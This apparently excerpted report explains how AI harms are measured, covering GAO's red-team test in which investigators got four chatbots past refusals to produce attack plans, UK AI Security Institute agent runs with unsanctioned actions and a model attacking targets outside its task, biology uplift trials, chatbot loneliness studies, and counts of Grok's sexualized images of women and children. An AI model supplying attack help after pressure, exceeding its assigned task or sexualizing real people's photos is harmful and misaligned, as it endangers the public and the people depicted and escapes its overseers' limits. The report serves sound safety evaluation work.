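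CCDH and CNN tested finished products, so their results can't show which part of a product caused it to help or refuse. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) designed an audit that comes closer to showing this. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in multi-message conversations that tried to provoke harmful answers, using harm categories from Bill C-34, a proposed Canadian law. The Centre distinguishes the model from two systems that a company builds on it: the consumer application and a simpler version that software developers connect to their own apps.

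If the developer version gives a harmful answer and the consumer application refuses, the application's extra safeguards probably caused the refusal. If both give harmful answers, the model's training is a more likely cause, and other companies' apps that use the model may have the same problem. The comparison is imperfect because the developer version can have its own filters. The Centre treats that version only as the closest outsiders can get to the model itself.

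A March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry* rated how appropriately different versions of ChatGPT answered prompts that a person with psychosis might write. Counting refusals would be little use here, because a person who describes a delusion may not be asking for anything forbidden. A friendly answer that accepts the delusion could be worse than a blunt refusal, and a refusal could leave someone in a crisis without help. The ratings can show whether one version of ChatGPT responded better than another to the same prompts, but not how ChatGPT ranks against Claude or Gemini.

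### GAO's four attack plans

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested four commercial AI platforms at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They ran one test on each platform, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

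All four platforms responded to the prompts with safeguards, such as refusing to answer, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around these using techniques that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as common. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO withheld the prompts and techniques, and it labelled the platforms A to D so that readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

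Some of the safeguards may have acted too late to prevent anything. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A study that counted every triggered safeguard as a success would have credited all four platforms with stopping plans that the investigators obtained anyway.

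GAO judged the plans largely viable after doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts. But one plan proposed a date when the expected event wasn't taking place, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators changed some checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction, so "viable" is an informed judgement rather than the result of carrying out the plans.

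The investigators also contributed to the plans by combining the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO referred to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is evidence of what ChatGPT supplied, but it doesn't show that a less experienced person could have turned the same answers into a workable plan.

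### Why GAO's test can't rank the platforms

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing platforms. Publishing the missing names would therefore not make a comparison possible.

GAO's investigators tested each of the four platforms once, and each platform failed. A platform that fails only 5% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of failing a single one, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one failure is compatible with any failure rate above about 5%. One platform could therefore fail almost every time and another only occasionally, and both could have produced GAO's result.

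The platforms also faced different tasks, so if Platform A had resisted for ten hours and Platform C for two, the reason might have been that the bombing scenario was harder than the grid scenario. Random assignment prevents investigators from deliberately giving a favored platform the easier task, but it can't make the tasks equally difficult. With only two platforms per scenario, the two strongest could also easily be assigned the same scenario by chance.

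To rank the platforms, researchers would need to test each one many times on both scenarios, with testers of similar skill and the same time limit. If one platform's true failure rate were 90% and another's 60%, researchers would need about 30 independent tests of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At up to 12 hours per test, that could take up to 360 hours per platform.

GAO needed far fewer tests to show that a failure was possible. If a company claims that its safeguards reliably stop people from planning attacks, one verified failure is strong evidence against the claim. The safeguards failed in all four tests, which also suggests that the failures weren't rare accidents. If all four platforms had the same failure rate, and that rate were below about 47%, four failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But the investigators were skilled and were trying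 to get around the safeguards, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary user asks once.

The difference in testing methods explains how Claude could refuse 49 of 72 requests in the CCDH test and still produce attack information for GAO. CCDH's testers hinted at violence and then asked plain questions, whereas GAO's investigators kept going after a refusal. A product can be good at detecting anger in a teenager's messages and still give harmful information to an adult who persists and lies about the purpose of a request.

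### What the platforms added to GAO's plans

GAO says that the information in the plans wasn't new, but that the platforms combined it within hours rather than weeks or months. By saying the information wasn't new, GAO concedes that much of the hazard already existed. The claim about speed is a claim about uplift, and GAO's test had no comparison group that could support it.

Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Without that comparison, GAO's four tests don't show whether a similar team with only a search engine would have needed 14 hours, which would mean the platforms saved very little time, or three weeks, which would be much more concerning.

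The companies mostly responded that their products had changed. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the answers on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this result. A replay is also an easier test to pass than the original, because GAO's investigators could change their approach after each refusal, while a replay uses a fixed set of requests.

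Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). But it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes its request for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep the prompts out of a public report, but without them, independent researchers can't check the findings. Giving each company its own transcripts in confidence would help it fix the problems, although the public would still have to trust GAO's account or the company's.

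### Agents that went beyond their task

CCDH and GAO tested what chatbots say when a person seeks help with violence. Researchers who test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, can also count harmful actions that nobody requested. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs, 17 of them by one model.

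If the institute had divided the runs equally between two models that were equally likely to misbehave, and the 19 actions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur in only about one in 1,400 such studies.

However, the 19 actions weren't independent, because they all occurred in 10 runs. An agent that takes one forbidden action may take several more to finish the same job, so a fairer comparison counts the runs in which a model took at least one forbidden action.

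The other models took only two actions together, so they can account for at most two of the 10 runs. If each run used a single model, the model with 17 actions accounts for eight or nine. In the illustration with two equally risky models, a split of eight to two or worse would occur about 11% of the time, and a split of nine to one or worse about 2% of the time. The evidence that the models differ is therefore much weaker than the earlier figure of 1 in 1,400 suggested.

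The strength of the evidence also depends on how many runs each model had. If one model had 80% of the runs, we would expect it to have about eight of the 10 bad runs even if it were no more dangerous than the others. If four equally dangerous models had the same number of runs, the probability that any one of them would have eight or more of the bad runs is about 1 in 600. If most of the bad runs came from one task, they would show how the model handled that task but would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on others.

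In September, the institute reported a simulated test in which agents could attack targets outside their assigned task. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous hacking, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Each run counts once, however many steps the attack takes, so these rates avoid the problem of clustered actions.

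Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's, but how strong this evidence is again depends on the number of runs. The percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The percentages would also fit 7 of 24 and 1 of 16, and chance would then produce such a gap about 11% of the time. Comparisons should therefore publish the counts along with the rates.

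Simulating the targets kept real companies from harm, but the test does not show how Astra would behave if it believed the targets were real. The classifiers were off, so the result describes the model's tendencies rather than the product OpenAI released. The result is most useful for deciding how much protection the model needs, since the safety of a model that attacks outside its task in more than a quarter of runs would depend heavily on filters and human supervision.

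## Trials with human participants

A randomized trial can show how access to a model changes people's results on a task, which test prompts can't. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants a model and let the others use only baseline tools, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference in their results is an estimate of uplift.

A prompt test doesn't measure what a person can do with the model's answer. They may misunderstand it, overlook a mistake in it or lack the manual skill to carry it out. They might also have succeeded without the model, and GAO's test had no comparison group that could rule this out.

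A person can learn a skill for the first time only once, so researchers have to compare people who use a model with other people who don't. If participants chose their own group, the most determined might choose the model and do better because of their determination. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as patience. The groups can still differ by chance, and these differences tend to be larger when the groups are small.

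### How the biology trial worked

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with biology that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and search engines' AI summaries blocked.

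Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they look for people with a similar level of skill. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew more theory than a random member of the public. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment.

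The task also had to be safe. The researchers were interested in reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had participants practice the skills separately on harmless materials, so that nobody made a dangerous virus or carried out the whole process. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two side tasks covered measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

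Hong and colleagues decided before the trial that the main outcome would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, so they couldn't choose whichever result looked most interesting afterwards. Participants knew whether they had a language model, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. After the trial, the researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favored one.

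In the main analysis, the researchers included all 153 participants and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. Excluding those 25 could have made a group look more successful just because its frustrated members had dropped out.

### What the novices achieved

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with language models and five without.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Relative risk |
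|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |

The main result is not evidence that the models made people worse at the work. One more success would have raised the language-model group's success rate to 6.5%, almost the same as the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

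The cell-growing results are the strongest sign that the models helped with any single task. The difference among all participants just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, while the difference among regular attenders met it. But the second comparison excludes people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would look significant about 19% of the time.

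Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. If 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% would complete it with language models, with an interval of about 7% to 26%.

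For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a relative risk of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would be wrong.

Participants with language models also tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This suggests that the models helped people get started, though the steps aren't independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. In the transcripts, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what careful laboratory work looks like.

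### Why the trial proves neither safety nor danger

The intervals include effects that would more than double a novice's chances of success, which makes it hard to conclude that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues also calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

At the lower end of the estimated range, the models make no difference or somewhat reduce the user's chances of success, which counts against concluding that they were dangerous. Even a clear gain on these tasks would not show that a novice could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Real attackers would have to obtain these themselves and connect all the steps. However, the companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, which removed an obstacle that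 ordinary users may face.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who may ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. Its results can't be used to rank the companies, because participants could use any of the models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and switch freely among them. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was added for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the trial provides very little evidence about either. It did not test later models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

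Hong and colleagues note that leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet novices who used such models gained modestly at best. In mid-2025, a model's high test score was therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with it in a laboratory, although people commonly infer one from the other.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. For two groups of equal size, researchers can estimate how many people they need for 80% power with this formula:

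people per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 is the constant for a two-sided test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Researchers need 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm, to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%.

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 participants per arm. This was reasonable given that they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence, since detecting a gap that large takes far fewer people than detecting a small one. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study also overestimated the completion rates, with average forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the language-model group.

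In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that 80% power is too low for safety research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95%, which raises the 7.85 in the formula to about 13.

| Success rates to distinguish | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | about 130 |
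| 5% and 10% | about 430 | about 715 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 | about 6,400 |

The last row shows the size of gap that might separate two competing models. Trials that compare a model with the internet are already difficult, and trials that compare two frontier models may need several thousand people per arm. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours, each. At that rate, even a trial with 430 people in each of two arms would take participants about 127,000 hours in total.

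An easier task reduces the number of participants needed (first row), because more people succeed and a doubling of the success rate is a larger gap. But we learn less from easy tasks about the difficult ones that worry biosecurity experts. Counting the steps each person completes is a compromise, and it let Hong and colleagues find a pattern they could not have found from nine successes.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to stop treating a non-significant result as a sign of safety. They propose an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase in what users can do. By that standard, the biology trial's main result is reassuring about the models it tested, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62. With a twofold limit, the same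 data would fail the test. Whether such a trial is reassuring therefore depends largely on the limit, so researchers should set it before they see the results.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, but this ratio is unreliable when success is very rare. If someone succeeds with AI and nobody in the comparison group does, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability. But zero successes among 76 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. If the model had no effect and only one person in the whole trial succeeded, that person would be in the AI group about half the time. A single success should prompt a larger trial before anyone concludes that the model gave people a new ability.

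### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Trials can also measure whether a product harms the person using it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

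The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice). Each condition had about 109 people.

In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But the version of ChatGPT affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the expressive voice. Someone who used it for six minutes a day was about average in the expressive-voice group but unusually keen in the text group. Matching people by time therefore compares different kinds of people and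 loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

The result that attracted the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so this association doesn't show that heavier use caused the differences.

Heavy users of a chatbot could end a trial lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup during the trial, and their loneliness score rises to 3 on a four-point scale, while everyone else scores 2. If 60 of those 100 turn to the chatbot and become heavy users, compared with 180 of the other 900, heavy users will average 2.25 and light users 2.05.

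In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues make this objection to the trial. They think it more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that a few minutes a day made them lonely, since average use was only 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They also complain that the researchers analyzed loneliness at the end of the trial instead of the change from the beginning. That complaint is weaker, because the analysis already adjusted for initial loneliness. With that adjustment, using the change as the outcome would have given exactly the same estimate for daily use. The analysis couldn't account for anything that happened later, such as the breakups in the example.

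The association isn't evidence of safety either. Ophir and colleagues acknowledge that four weeks is too short to reveal long-term dependence and that vulnerable people may react differently from the average participant. The "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use came after a week of using ChatGPT, so they would already include any effect from that week.

### The missing group without a chatbot

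Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so comparing its nine conditions can't show whether using ChatGPT helped people, harmed them or had no effect. Participants became slightly less lonely on average and also socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Smaller companion-chatbot studies show why a control group matters. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness declined gradually in both the chatbot group and the control group. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the whole decline to the chatbot. Comparing the groups showed that loneliness after the chatbot session was significantly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days.

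*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. These results may not conflict with those of the first study, which measured people just after they had talked to the chatbot. A brief lift in mood could fade without changing how lonely someone is over several weeks.

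The right comparison group depends on the question. Ophir and colleagues would compare personal conversations with non-personal ones, because this separates the effect of emotional conversation from the effect of using a chatbot at all. A parent deciding whether to allow the product needs a trial whose comparison group doesn't use it. Word games are a reasonable activity for that group because, like the chatbot, they give people something to do each day.

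### Varying the dose

Researchers could find out whether heavy use causes harm by randomly assigning the amount of use, as Ophir and colleagues recommend. One group might talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day and another for an hour. Some people would ignore their instructions, but comparing the groups as assigned would still be fair.

Researchers can also vary how strongly a model shows a single trait. In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported an experiment that varied how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user. Commercial products differ in many features, so even a randomized trial of two of them can't show which feature made users more dependent. When researchers change only one trait, they can attribute a difference in outcomes to that trait.

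Testing several doses also shows how the effect changes with the dose. Suppose that 10% of users become dependent on a model with none of the trait, 18% on a model with a moderate amount, and 10% on a model with so much that people find it off-putting. A trial of only the two extremes would show no difference in dependence, and a developer who relied on it might choose the middle setting, which is the most harmful of the three.

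### Models that change during a trial

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside those companies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. If 5% of the control group succeeded, a two-arm trial of that size could reliably detect an improvement only if at least about 23% of the treatment group succeeded.

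The practitioners' most distinctive problem was that a chatbot, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, can change during the study. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If participants use different versions at the same time, they don't all receive the same treatment. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result covers more than one version of the product. The biology trial had this second problem when GPT-5 arrived.

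The proposed remedy is for companies to give researchers a fixed version throughout the trial, with a label identifying the model and its settings. Only the companies can provide this for closed models. A fixed version will also be older by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and a trial with ten times as many people would probably take longer.

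Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests, using past trials to learn the relationship. Researchers would run a new trial when the predicted uplift was worrying, along with occasional checks. This would be much cheaper than running a trial for every model, but there are few past trials to learn from, and the biology trial showed that test scores can be only loosely related to laboratory success. For now, such predictions seem more useful for deciding which model to test next than for declaring one safe.

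### Control groups that use AI

Members of the control group can secretly use a chatbot on their phones, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is. This is harder to prevent than cheating in a drug trial, where participants usually can't obtain the drug on their own. Suppose that a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and that 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's rate rises to 13%, so the measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 7. The number of people needed for 80% power then rises from about 200 per arm to about 440.

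The practitioners suggested blocking AI tools on the study's own computers, keeping the groups apart, monitoring what people use, and ending with an amnesty in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Hong and colleagues took several of these steps. Four of the 76 people in their internet group reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Rewards are harder to design. A bonus for success makes participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

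As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, a control group without AI represents fewer real users. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want researchers to state exactly which tools the control group had and why, and to agree on standard sets of tools so that readers can compare trials.

### Safe tasks and real harm

A safe task can differ from the real harm in ways that change the result. One practitioner designing a cybersecurity study worried that the simulated networks might not be realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. Another warned that a study can usually test only one or a few ways of causing harm, so finding no uplift in those doesn't rule out uplift in others.

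Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on other tasks. Researchers would describe each task by a set of features and calculate how similar any two tasks are. Performance on the safe task would have to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks before researchers used it to draw conclusions about less similar ones. This is a modest requirement, since it can leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't ethically take the final step of testing whether people who do well on the safe task would do well at making a weapon. The shared task libraries that practitioners suggest would at least let several teams test the same proxy and consult the same specialists about how realistic it is.

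Vaccaro and colleagues would also add a third arm in which the AI works alone. If the AI does as well alone as it does with a person, the participants may only be passing on its answers, and their lack of skill offers little protection. A chatbot would need a robot to do laboratory work alone, but the comparison is already practical for fraud or hacking. The comparison matters more as agents take over people's work, because a trial with novices can then underestimate what someone could achieve by leaving the agent to work alone.

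Participants' expectations and skills also affect results. People who know they have AI may try harder, or they may trust it too much. Researchers can keep the people who score the results from knowing who had AI, as Hong and colleagues did, but participants will still know whether they are using a chatbot. Practitioners recommend measuring how well participants use AI and, if necessary, training them first. In the biology trial, people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. That could mean the models could offer little more help, or that a four-hour course wasn't enough to teach people how to get more help from them.

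One practitioner suggested using the release of new features to run trials. A company that can't give a feature to everyone at once could choose the first users at random, or by something unrelated to their health or ability, and compare them with those still waiting. Such a study could include far more people than a laboratory trial, and they would be using the product as they normally do. It would suit questions about loneliness or dependence better than questions about weapons. The company would have to cooperate, and someone would still have to measure outcomes in both groups.

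## Counting harm in real use

Trials can show cause and effect, but few people take part in them, and the participants know they are being studied. To learn what happens among hundreds of millions of ordinary users, researchers have to rely mainly on public posts, company logs, doctors' notes and news reports. They can count cases in each source, but to calculate a rate of harm they also need a total to divide by, such as the number of users or conversations, which is often missing.

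| Source | What researchers count | What they miss | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Harmful images or posts that a product published | Private outputs, and often whether the people shown consented | All the product's public outputs in that period |
| Usage logs | Users or messages that a company's software flags | What happened to the users afterwards | Active users, or messages, in that period |
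| Health records | Patients whose notes connect a chatbot with their symptoms | Patients whose doctors didn't ask or didn't write it down | Patients who used a chatbot, a number that is usually unknown |
| Incident reports | Events that somebody reported | Events that nobody reported | People exposed to the product, whom the databases don't count |

### How CCDH counted Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users can ask it to alter a picture in someone's post, and it posts the result where anyone can see it. In late December 2025, X let users do this with one click, and they began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Because the results were public, outsiders could count them.

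The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)'s *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, when Grok posted about 4.6 million images. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 and judged 12,995 of them to be sexualized and 101 to be sexualized images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so multiplying these counts by 231 gives the published estimates of about 3 million sexualized images and 23,000 sexualized images of children.

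The last column shows how far chance alone could have moved the estimates:

| Type of image | Count in sample | Share of sample | Estimated total | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized, any age | 12,995 | 65% | 3.0 million | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualized, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,000 | 19,000–28,000 |

The second interval is much wider relative to its estimate because it is based on only 101 images. CCDH's published figure of 23,338 is therefore far more precise than the data allow.

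### How far people checked the images

An AI tool decided which images were sexualized, and CCDH gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. The F1 score combines the tool's sensitivity with the share of flagged images that really are sexualized:

F1 = 2 × correctly flagged images ÷ (flagged images + truly sexualized images)

A tool that scores 95% may flag too many images or too few. If all its errors were false alarms, the sample contained about 11,760 sexualized images and the total on X was about 2.7 million. If all its errors were misses, the sample contained about 14,360 and the total was about 3.3 million. The possible error from the tool is therefore about ten times the sampling error. Even the lower total is very large, so the main finding holds.

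The count of children is more sensitive to false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless image in a thousand would flag about 20 of the 20,000 images by mistake, equal to a fifth of the 101 counted. Without those 20, the estimate would fall to about 19,000. But CCDH used the software only to find candidates, and people then checked that the person in each image was clearly under 18, which should have removed most false alarms.

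Human review can't recover images that the software never flagged. If the software found only 80% of the sexualized images of children, the sample would contain about 126 and the total would be about 29,000. CCDH also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count. If the reviewers judged ages correctly, the count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. They couldn't be certain whether a realistic image showed someone of 17 or 19, but the word "clearly" suggests that they left out doubtful cases.

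Results from a later OpenAI tool show why such checks matter. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers examined the tool's alerts on images from real use and confirmed 72% as new child abuse material. Counting every alert would have overstated the amount of new material by about 39%.

### Consent and prompts

CCDH classed a realistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation; in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or with sexual fluids. It didn't examine the prompts or the original pictures. The 3 million could therefore include a photograph of a stranger that someone altered without permission, a user's picture of herself in a bikini, a picture of an invented person, and a photograph that was already sexualized before Grok changed the background. Only some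 of these images were made without consent, and CCDH says it can't estimate how many.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, looked at what users asked for. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. About 95% of the mentions were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok hadn't written the original post. This suggests that people were often altering someone else's picture. These figures don't measure consent, though, because most of the mentions may have asked Grok for something other than an image.

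The individual prompts are clearer evidence. In one thread, a young person posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose. Bouchaud found that Grok complied each time. Several prompts concerned the same post, so the 23,000 images could show far fewer than 23,000 children.

### Other counts of the same images

The New York Times published its own estimate on the same day as CCDH. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images posted, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

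The Times's 41% and CCDH's 65% conflict less than they appear to, because CCDH also counted men and children, and The Times described its estimate as conservative. Bouchaud's sample allows a rough check of the 41%. In it, 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which suggests that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing. A manual review of 100 images gave similar shares. The two teams used different software and reached nearly the same figure, although Bouchaud's images mostly came from before the busiest days.

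The counts of children agree much less. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these images and identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, while CCDH counted 101 in its own sample of 20,000, the same size as Bouchaud's. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Bouchaud used a narrower definition, covered earlier days and didn't claim that the sample was representative. If the share in all 4.6 million images were 30 in 20,000, the total would be about 7,000 instead of CCDH's 23,000. Uncertainty about what to count therefore affects the total more than sampling error, which gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000.

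Two more counts show how much the definition matters. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites a Bloomberg report on an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour during one day in late December. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which found about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the image stream it observed.

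| Count | Period | What it covers | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | about 190 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | at least 140 |
| Analysis reported by Bloomberg | 24 hours in late December | Sexualized images | up to 110 |
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Nonconsensual sexualized images in the stream it observed | about 1 |

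CCDH's figure was 190 images a minute and Copyleaks's was one, and a newspaper could truthfully report either. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and applied a much stricter test to each image than CCDH did, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

### What the Grok counts say about the product

Grok almost certainly made these images, since its own account posted them. It is harder to estimate how many similar images people would have made without it. Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before the surge and about 14 times as many in the next nine. Conger and colleagues report that the number fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users. This rise and fall suggest that easy, free access and the publicity around it led to most of the images, though some users might otherwise have used other "nudifying" tools.

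The counts can't show whether Grok was worse than a rival's image generator, because they cover only images shared publicly on X (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026), and most products deliver images privately. Grok's app and website also let users make sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual or otherwise explicit uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that could be lawful adult material, but the public samples would miss anything users kept private.

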